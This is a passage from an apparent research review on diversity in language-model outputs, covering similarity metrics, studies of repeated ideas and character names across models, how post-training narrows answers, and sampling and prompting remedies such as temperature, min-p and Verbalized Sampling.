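A random draw of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 contains about 632 different words. The plain ratio of different words to total words is 0.63, but EAD is 1. Researchers can repeat the calculation for sequences of two to five words (n-grams) and average the results.

EAD measures only wording, so it can rate two similar ideas as more diverse than two different ones. "Time is a river" and "Hours flow like water" express much the same idea, but all eight of their words are different, which gives an EAD of 1.00 with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" express different ideas, but they contain only five different words out of eight, which gives an EAD of 0.63 with the same vocabulary.

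Researchers who want to compare meaning use embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. For two lists u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity compares two answers using their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated. Averaging it over every pair of answers gives the mean pairwise similarity, and subtracting that from 1 gives a measure of diversity. But an embedding also reflects topic, language, length and register, so two answers to the same question can have a high similarity even when they express different ideas.

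Entailment-based diversity compares the claims that answers make. A classifier labels each pair of answers as an entailment (one implies the other), a contradiction, or neither. Contradictions raise the score and entailments lower it. This separates "taxes should rise" from "taxes should fall", which an embedding model may place close together because they share a topic and most of their words. A high score isn't always desirable, because a model's conflicting answers to a question about values may reflect either a range of views or inconsistency. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) acknowledge in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the score can't distinguish the two.

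*The Vendi Score* (2022) takes an idea from ecology and estimates the effective number of different answers. Put the similarities between n answers in a table K, with ones on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n. The table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, show how much of its pattern each independent direction accounts for. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

It is 1 if all the answers are identical and n if no two have anything in common.

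A small example shows what this adds to the average. Suppose a model writes four metaphors for time. Three are the same river metaphor, with a similarity of 1 to each other, and the fourth is about a thief, with a similarity of 0 to the rest. Three of the six pairs have a similarity of 1 and three have 0, so the mean is 0.5. The eigenvalues are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the Vendi score is

exp(0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386) = exp(0.562) = 1.75

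Suppose another model writes four different metaphors, and every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The mean is again 0.5, but the eigenvalues are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, and the Vendi score is 2.93. The Vendi score, unlike the mean, can distinguish a model that usually gives the same answer from one whose answers are all moderately related. Errors in the embedding similarities still affect the score.

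With real stories, the measures can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 stories per prompt from an Olmo 3 base model and from the reasoning model that post-training made from it:

| Measure | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| EAD (wording) | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Mean embedding distance (meaning) | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score (out of 16) | 6.9 | about 2.6 |

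After post-training, the wording was far more varied, but the stories were much closer in meaning. A developer who tracked only vocabulary would have concluded that training had made the model more diverse. The entailment score after training was 1.12. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh entailments, so the stories' plots still differed.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding measures of diversity on three components: how many kinds of item a collection contains, how evenly the items are spread across the kinds, and how different the kinds are from each other. They built sequences of five datasets of 10,000 items each, changing one component at a time, and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Mean pairwise distance, which most studies use, did worse than several alternatives on all three components.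 A measure called graph entropy did best overall. All the measures were least accurate on differences between kinds, and they were less accurate on real text than on simulated data.

### Infinity-Chat and the "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that models resemble each other uses mean pairwise similarity. Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat, the collection behind the human ratings described earlier, by drawing 26,070 requests from logs of real conversations with GPT-4. For the similarity tests, they chose 100 human-checked requests from the collection and gathered 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models. The paper presents 25 of the models in detail.

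When a single model answered the same request 50 times, its answers were very similar. The average similarity between them was above 0.8 for 79% of the pairs of model and request, and above 0.9 for 44%. The answers were this repetitive even though the sampling settings allowed plenty of randomness.

Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o. Some of the overlap was word for word. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page, although models from the same developer are the most likely to do that.

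Jiang and colleagues call this pattern the Artificial Hivemind. In their main example, they asked for a metaphor about time and plotted 1,250 answers in two dimensions. They described two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver. As a baseline for the similarity scores, they randomly paired answers to different requests, and these pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

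### What a stricter comparison leaves

In their reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) accept most of these measurements but dispute what they mean. They collected new answers from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and obtained the original answers from 43 of the models in the first study.

Clustering the full embeddings with three different methods produced between 4 and 52 clusters per topic. A two-dimensional plot of the same data captured only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers, so it could easily make separate groups look like one.

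Cluster counts depend heavily on the method, so the more informative test used no embeddings. Claude Fable 5 read 750 of the new answers and recorded what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These figures total more than 100% because 132 answers offered a choice of metaphors. Of the 617 that gave only one, 85.1% used the river. In the original study's answers, the river's share was 90.2%, while weaving appeared in only 3.3%, less often than the thief.

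The weaver cluster therefore described the answers poorly, but correcting it makes them look more uniform. The effective number of metaphors, calculated like the Vendi score but from each metaphor's share of the answers, was 1.86 among answers built around a single metaphor. Two equally common metaphors would give 2.

Answers about time are also unusually uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues chose eleven other topics in advance, including love, silence and the Internet, and within single models, answers about time varied the least of the twelve. Averaged over the topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, which is still a strong concentration but much lower than the river's share of answers about time.

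Their main objection is to the random pairs. An answer about a fictional religion and one about doubling the oxygen in the air share no topic, vocabulary or format, so any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than these two, whoever wrote them. The random pairs have a median similarity of about 0.11, and only about 1 in 2,000 exceeds 0.8.

A fairer reference is a pair of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified these pairs in two ways, by clustering the embeddings for 50 requests and by having a language model label the ideas for 15 requests. The median similarities were 0.72 and 0.70. Their comparison takes the figures for all pairs from the part of the original study that used min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens intended to increase variety:

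| Answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by language-model labels | 54% | 20% |

A similarity above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers share an idea, since 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also score above 0.8. But scores that high are 1.9 to 3.1 times as common in the full set of pairs. Answering the same question explains some of the similarity, but not all of it.

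The ratio is only approximate, because the figures for all pairs and for different ideas come from different selections of requests and models. The stricter reference could also hide some homogenization, because all of its answers came from models. If the models share a way of writing, that raises the similarity of the different-idea pairs too. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in answers to different requests and found a similarity of 0.111 within a model and 0.109 between models. Style alone therefore adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ, but it might add more when the topic is the same. Testing that would require human answers.

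Another statistic in the original study has a similar problem. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers from all 25 models and counted how many models had written them, which averaged about 8. The count would be 1 if each model kept to its own kind of answer, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable, since 50 random picks from 25 equal groups nearly always include most of the groups. An average of 8 shows real overlap between models, but also that each model's answers still tend to resemble one another. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people with ordinary differences in imagination.

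The largest gap is that Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers to the same requests. The worry about an Artificial Hivemind is that models write within a narrower range than the people whose writing they might replace. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so models that keep choosing that metaphor may be reproducing a human habit or exaggerating it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid volunteers on three prompts, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

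No one has checked the similarity measures against human judgment on requests like these either. In a smaller comparison from 2021, embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of how varied the content was, but human raters did better.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis, including the split between rivers and weavers, may oversimplify creative expression, and that embeddings may not capture every kind of creative variation. They tested only English requests and could not identify the cause of the similarity.

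Repetition within a single model is the strongest part of this evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues collected newer answers from different models, using different requests, and found an average within-model similarity of 0.805, close to the original result. They dispute the original explanation and the comparison with people, and found that rewording a prompt can raise the measured variety.

### Counting characters' names

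Names avoid much of the difficulty with embeddings, because two characters either share a name or do not. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) used 20 models to generate 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Every story had to include the same kind of material, a set of five pictures or words in a fixed order. The researchers then calculated the probability that two characters picked at random have the same name. If there are N characters and name i occurs cᵢ times, this is

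Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose that out of ten characters, four are named Elara, two are named Elias, and the other four each have a different name. The probability that two characters picked at random share a name is (12 + 2) / 90, or about 16%.

With no instructions about names, the average probability was 7.3%, and a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. French was the only language in which a name, Leo, was in the top five for both stories and the civil register. Leo was given to 16.6% of the generated characters but only 0.7% of newborns. The register is not a true baseline for fiction, because novelists don't name characters in proportion to birth records either, but literary taste is unlikely to explain a difference of more than twenty times.

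Each model repeated a different name. Gemma 3 27B used Tiber most often in English, Ministral 3 14B used Elias, and Qwen 3.6 35B used Elara.

The study also tested hand-written instructions. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference. Giving each model a list of its 20 favourite names and banning them reduced the probability of a match from 7.3% to about 1.6%, but most of the remaining matches involved new favourites. Gemma began using Hemlock, and Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters before, called 78 of them Zorvath. The share of English characters with names found in the US birth records fell from 52% to 20%.

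A developer who measured the problem by counting only the banned names would have thought it almost solved. An optimizer whose scorer penalized a fixed list of overused phrases could likewise appear to succeed while new phrases replaced the old ones. Mozo Quesada and colleagues did much better with a program that kept a running count of the names in earlier stories and steered later stories away from the common ones. The program reduced the probability of a match to 0.4%, while the share of real names stayed much closer to its original level.

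### How models share ideas and keep their own habits

The classifier that Sun and colleagues trained can tell models apart even if their outputs are highly similar, because a classifier needs only one reliable difference, while embedding similarity depends on everything two texts have in common.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first for the subject and main idea and the second for the model's habits. One model's answer is (10, 1) and another's is (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is (100 − 1) / 101, or about 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The two answers are therefore easy to tell apart despite their high similarity.

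In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) did this with real answers. They gave 799 prompts, about half of them from Infinity-Chat, to eight models from different families, and used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues. A simple classifier using the embeddings identified the right model 66% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. For each prompt, they then averaged the eight models' embeddings and subtracted the average from each one, which raised accuracy to 84%. Removing what the answers shared made the models easier to identify, as would be expected if the shared content had been hiding consistent differences between them.

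The habits are mostly, but not entirely, in the wording. The classifier was right 81% of the time when it used all the available evidence (layout, grammar, vocabulary and embeddings). Modarres and colleagues then had another model paraphrase every answer, cut words from the beginning and end, and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 56%, still more than four times chance.

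Sun and colleagues took their texts apart in a similar way. Guessing would be right 20% of the time here:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Only the formatting, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

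The result for shuffled words shows how well vocabulary alone identifies a model. ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to the text". Among the rewritten versions, summaries lowered accuracy the most. These keep the main points but remove most details of expression, so the drop is what one would expect if models differ less in their main points than in how they present them. But 58.1% is still far above chance, so the models must also differ somewhat in what they include.

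Post-training may increase these differences. In the same study, the classifier identified 96.3% of texts from four post-trained models, compared with 87.3% from their base versions. Part of the gap may exist because the two groups answered different kinds of prompt, and part is almost certainly due to formatting. Using formatting alone, the classifier identified 77.7% of texts from the post-trained models but only 38.5% from the base models, which mostly write plain text. Training can make a model's voice more recognizable while also making the model repeat itself more.

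Some of the habits concern self-presentation. Desai and colleagues asked models to explain their guesses about which lab had produced a text, and the explanations from three models largely agreed. According to these explanations, OpenAI's models hedged their claims in news articles and pointed out gaps in the evidence instead of filling them. Google's models invented named sources and quotations, and used strong adjectives. Anthropic's models treated opposing views charitably and tended to end quietly. A reader could reasonably trust these articles to different degrees, even if they all covered the same event and reached the same conclusion.

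These differences make it much easier to identify the lab behind a text than the exact model. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model that Desai and colleagues tested, named the right lab for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, partly because it had little information about such new models.

Models from different developers can also come to sound alike. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts from Kimi K2.5 and 77% from Kimi K2.6 to their developer, Moonshot. But the three strongest detectors attributed at least 89% of texts from the next release, Kimi K3, to Claude. They also pointed to particular Claude habits in K3's texts, such as dry wit and dashes with spaces around them, and found them much less often in earlier Kimi models. So although a detector might guess a famous lab when it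 doesn't recognize a new model, that doesn't seem to fully explain the result.

In experiments by Sun and colleagues, training data largely determined a model's voice, and sharing it made different models harder to tell apart. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, which reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. When they trained two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, a classifier told the copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

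All of these results come from differences in weights. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of ways to trace a text to its source, warns that identification is also sensitive to the system prompt and sampling settings. An optimized system prompt could therefore make a model harder to recognize or give it new recognizable habits.

### People who write with a model

When a model gives similar answers, the people who use them can start to write and think more alike. In 2024, Doshi and Hauser found that access to a model's ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more similar to each other. The same year, Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less diverse across authors when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which examines 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer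 interaction, cites both studies, along with similar results for brainstorming, where people who used a language model felt more productive but their ideas as a group became more alike.

The writers are unlikely to notice this loss, because each of them sees only one story, and it is better than it would have been. Someone would have to compare many stories to see the loss, and no single writer has a reason to do that.

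Later results are more mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), some students had access to AI while they learned about a topic and wrote an essay. A detector found much more AI-generated text in their essays than in other students', but the essays were no more alike. Their length, readability and range of vocabulary also hardly changed. When the students wrote again without AI a week later, the traces of AI text disappeared. Using some of a model's text doesn't always make a group's writing more uniform, at least by the measures in that experiment.

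The result can also depend on which aspect of the writing researchers measure. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays in five conditions on six aspects of structure. AI improved quality in every condition and made the essays more alike in some respects, but more varied in the number of perspectives they considered and in how they moved between abstract and concrete points. Averaging all six aspects could have hidden both effects.

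The same study is one of the few with evidence about prompts. With one model, a more specific prompt turned a loss of variety in depth of argument into a gain. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves and did not study students' real conversations with a model, so the effect might differ in a classroom.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that experiments usually have a person do the writing while the model offers suggestions or ideas. When a model produces most of the text and a person contributes at only one stage, the variety of the results may depend on which stage that is. Earlier studies rarely varied the stage.

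## Where in training the narrowing arises and what reverses it

A developer who wants more varied answers needs to know which part of training made them similar. Better example answers in post-training should help if the current examples are responsible, but may achieve little if the base model already favors the same few answers. Most users can't retrain a model, so they need to know how much variety a prompt or sampling setting can restore. The studies below examined training or tested human-written prompts, and none ran a prompt optimizer.

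### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues could measure the loss stage by stage because the developers of Olmo 3 published the model as it stood after each stage. The comparison covers 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each. The post-trained versions descend from the same base model by three routes:

- Think, the reasoning model, first imitates about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning follow.
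- Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model and imitates about 2.2 million more examples, which come from a wider range of sources and leave out the written reasoning. It then goes through the same two later stages.
- RL-Zero goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Every version answered each request 16 times, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The table shows how much variety in meaning each stage removed or added, in percentage points of the base model's level:

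| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same methods in the same order but lost variety at different points, so the methods alone can't explain the losses. Karouzos and colleagues point to the data. Two related teacher models tend to write similar answers, and a model that imitates them closely will do the same. Instruct's fine-tuning began from a Think model that had kept only 38% of the base model's variety. Instruct's broader examples raised that figure to 62%, which restored some of the variety that Think's narrower examples had removed but still left Instruct 38 points below the base model.

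This isn't a clean test of the data, however, because the two sets of examples differ in format and content as well as in the number of teachers, and Instruct didn't start from the base model. The two models also finished within four points of each other, so the broader examples delayed the loss more than they reduced it.

RL-Zero's result fits the earlier point that a score doesn't favor one correct solution over another. The kind of reward still made some difference. Versions trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, while versions trained on code that had to pass tests kept 88%. But RL-Zero was less reliable than the other models. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K at the first attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

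### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, whose loss does no harm. To separate that loss from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the average distance in meaning among all of a model's answers (D_a) and among only the correct ones (D_c). If, for example, training lowered D_a from 0.30 to 0.10 and D_c from 0.22 to 0.10, the total fall would be 0.20, and 0.12 of it, or 60%, would remain after excluding the wrong answers.

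The actual share of the fall that remained varied widely between tasks. It was about 83% on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, and 57% to 64% in mathematics. On two sets of programming problems, it was 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. Critics who object to the loss of variety and defenders who call it quality control can therefore both be right, but about different tasks.

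When a model's correct answers become less varied, a developer gains less from sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, voting this way raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, though Think had much less room to improve. Algebra problems allow a fairer comparison, because an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning switched off both started at about 49%. The RL-Zero model gained 15 points from voting, while Think gained 7 and had half as much variety among its correct answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most common answer was too often the misconception.

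Stories have no correct answer, so the split doesn't apply to them. Think's and Instruct's stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, even though post-training had cut the effective number of different stories by more than half. The automated judge, GPT-4.1 mini, compared two stories at a time and couldn't detect repetition across comparisons, so a model could win every one with much the same story. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Think and Instruct are better for someone who wants one good story, but the win rate doesn't measure the loss of variety, which matters to someone who wants a dozen different ones.

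### Is the base model already repetitive?

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the preference for a few answers begins in pretraining and that post-training only exposes or strengthens it. They measured similarity after each post-training stage in four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families, using 100 requests from Infinity-Chat. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised this only modestly. The ranking of requests by how similar their answers were also changed little between stages, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

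Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B themselves to find out what fine-tuning had contributed. They used 950 general examples and added 30 metaphors to teach the format, none of them about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The resulting model still had a favorite image for each topic except hope, where its answers were more varied. Those favorites probably came from the base model, since the examples hadn't supplied them.

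The researchers then added a single metaphor for each test topic and trained the model again. When the new metaphor used the image that was already most popular, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most popular image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. Implausible metaphors about food had no such effect. One training example began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", but the model kept comparing time to a river.

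However, the model did learn the implausible metaphor about time when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Those copies made up less than 1% of the roughly 990 examples, so the conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one is too strong. One example is enough to strengthen a preference the base model already has, and introducing a new one takes a few more. Post-training datasets are far larger and can easily repeat a pattern several times, although they may also require more copies.

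The more direct evidence for Fortier and colleagues' view comes from base models that had no fine-tuning. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama's base model produced images ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added before that opening, 87% of its metaphors were about a river. With the same prompt, Olmo 3's base model compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers and Qwen3's did so in 76%. Each model had narrowed sharply, but not all to the same image. For doubt, however, all three most often used a shadow.

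A base model can therefore be varied after one opening and repetitive after another. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to answer every request as an assistant, which may keep it repetitive whatever the opening. This would explain why the base model in Karouzos and colleagues' study looked so varied, and why RL-Zero, which was never trained to imitate an assistant's answers, stayed varied. The base model's repetition doesn't show that the assistant's habits come from human writing. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's pretraining data may have included more assistant-like text, since the model needed less prompting to converge, and some of the "latent" preference could have come from that text.

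### What post-training adds

A different test shows that post-training also does its own damage. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. They repeated each request 200 times and compared how often the model chose each option with the stated probabilities. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In this example, a model that always chooses A has an error of (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

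The base versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen weren't good at this either, with average errors of 0.19 to 0.20, but the instruction-tuned versions were worse, with errors of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. In the OLMo 2 family, the error rose at every stage, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference optimization and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen with much more pretraining, mainly on code, did slightly better than the original base model, so the increase wasn't caused simply by more training.

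Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of fine-tuning directly. They took the difference between the tuned and the base weights, multiplied it by a factor α, and added it back to the base model:

θ = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base)

For OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning, the error was 0.236 at α = 0 and 0.317 at α = 1. It reached 0.410 at α = 1.25, which exaggerates the change fine-tuning made. The prompts stayed the same, so the change in weights must have caused the increase.

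Together, these experiments suggest that pretraining largely determines which answers a model favors, and that post-training largely determines how strongly it favors them. Karouzos and colleagues found that broader examples restored some variety, which supports the claim about post-training. One of the best-known habits of current models is an exception to the claim about pretraining.

### The lighthouse keeper called Elias

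Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts as simple as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words, including Elias, Mara, keeper and clockmaker, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. More than half had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

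Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source in Olmo 3's training data, which is public. The figures below are occurrences per million words:

| Word | Models' stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in the pretraining ones, so post-training is the more likely source. But only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contain any of the eleven words, and the number of lighthouse stories is lower still, because the eleven words include ordinary ones such as "baker" and "mayor". Much of the rest is fan fiction or adult material, which Olmo 3 doesn't usually write.

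Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this work as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Hamilton and Mimno are more cautious, concluding that frequency in the training data can't explain why the pattern dominates. They suggest that alignment may steer a model away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the bland stories as the safest to imitate. The eleven words do become more common in the later stages' data, appearing in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% for preference optimization and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. The study didn't include a direct test, such as removing the 3,053 stories and retraining the model.

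The low pretraining figures also don't rule out a preference in the base model. They measure how often a name occurs in all fiction, which may differ greatly from how likely the name is after a helpful assistant has agreed to write a story.

### When a model is too varied

Low variety isn't an inevitable result of fine-tuning. Skobelev and colleagues, whose models learned from human survey answers and code, compared each model with the people it was meant to resemble. They used the collision probability C, the chance that two independent answers to the same request match, and took the ratio

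R = C(model) / C(people)

R is 1 when the model's answers are as varied as people's, above 1 when they are less varied, and below 1 when they are more varied. If 90% of people answer yes and 10% answer no, two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If a model answers yes only 60% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so R is 0.52/0.82, or about 0.63. The model's answers are more varied than people's, and they also represent people's answers less accurately.

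Skobelev and colleagues show why errors in fine-tuning can go either way. Let p be the people's probabilities and b the model's average error in each of them. The expected difference between the two collision probabilities is

variance between training runs + |b|² + 2(p · b)

The first two terms can't be negative, so they can only add to repetition. The third is negative when the model gives too little probability to the popular answers. In the example, b is (−0.3, +0.3). If the training runs don't vary, the sum is 0 + 0.18 − 0.48 = −0.30, which is the fall from 0.82 to 0.52.

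Before the extra training, three of the four models repeated survey answers too often, with typical values of R between 1.6 and 2.9. On the coding problems, R ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Once the models had enough human examples, R moved towards 1 from both sides. A proof explains this by showing that the difference in collision probability between the models and people can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the people's distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1.

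The guarantee applies to whatever distribution the examples come from. When two similar models write the examples, as they did for Think, a model that imitated them perfectly would still produce a narrow range of outputs.

### Temperature and min-p sampling

The simplest remedy is to change how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities. A model gives every possible token a raw score, and the program divides these scores by a setting called temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens have scores that differ by g, the odds between them at temperature T are exp(g / T) to 1, so a higher temperature brings their probabilities closer together.

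Raising the temperature works poorly when the gap is very large. In GPT-4o, Jang and colleagues measured gaps of more than 14 on some tasks. Even at a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows, a gap of 14 means odds of about 1,100 to 1. A 70–30 split would need a temperature of about 17, which would also make many irrelevant tokens nearly as likely as sensible ones.

Temperature has a larger effect when the gaps between options are moderate, but it can't change which options are more likely than others. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested this on a small Llama model with public opinion questions. The best single temperature reduced the average distance between the model's answers and people's answers from 0.22 to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires already knowing how people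 answered.

Min-p sampling discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. At a setting of 0.1, if the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, the cutoff is 0.05. The "Artificial Hivemind" study found that answers stayed very similar under min-p, and concluded that model developers need to fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one sampling method's failure is weak evidence about other remedies, especially when that method may not increase variety. A reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers found that min-p had no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity.

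### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested five alternatives to the prompt "Write a metaphor about" a topic, collecting 50 answers to every version from 15 models on 12 topics. In one alternative they just asked for a creative metaphor, in another they told the model to avoid whatever most language models would write, and in a third they gave it the role of a poet known for startling imagery.

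All five prompts increased the variety in the embeddings. The poet prompt increased it most, raising the effective number of directions in which the answers varied from 17.4 to 28.9 within a model and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all models. Longer answers can't explain this, since the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

The effect on ideas was less clear. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so some of the new variety could be metaphors that make little sense.

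### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the typicality-bias explanation, also developed Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method in which the user asks the model for several answers at once, usually five, each with a probability. A program can then choose one at random or use them all. The prompt can also ask for unusual answers, such as only those with a probability below 10%. Lowering this limit increases the variety.

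Zhang and colleagues reason that a model with collapsed outputs nearly always gives the most likely reply, so it helps to make a request whose most likely reply is itself varied. The most likely reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, while the most likely reply to a request for five jokes with their probabilities is a set of jokes, which they expect to resemble the range the model learned in pretraining. They checked this by asking Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states. Its stated probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often the states appear in a large pretraining dataset (KL divergence 0.12).

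In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. It also kept more of the base model's diversity after post-training. On a poetry task, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. After preference optimization, the score was 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling, or two thirds of the base model's level.

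Much of the benefit may come simply from requesting several answers together. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

| Task | One answer at a time | Five answers in a list | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

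Asking for a plain list accounts for nearly all the improvement on jokes but almost none on stories, where the probabilities, or the rest of the prompt's wording, seem to matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4% with the plain request and 93.8% with probabilities.

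Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The standard version of the method lowered quality, most of all in the smaller models. It also requires roughly five times as much output, because the model writes five answers to use one.

Another limit is that the method treats each request separately, so it can't tell that it gave another user the same name an hour ago. Mozo Quesada and colleagues dealt with this in the program that reduced repeated names in stories. The model writes a story with placeholders for the characters and then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. The program chooses set i with a probability proportional to

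p̂ᵢ × exp(−λsᵢ)

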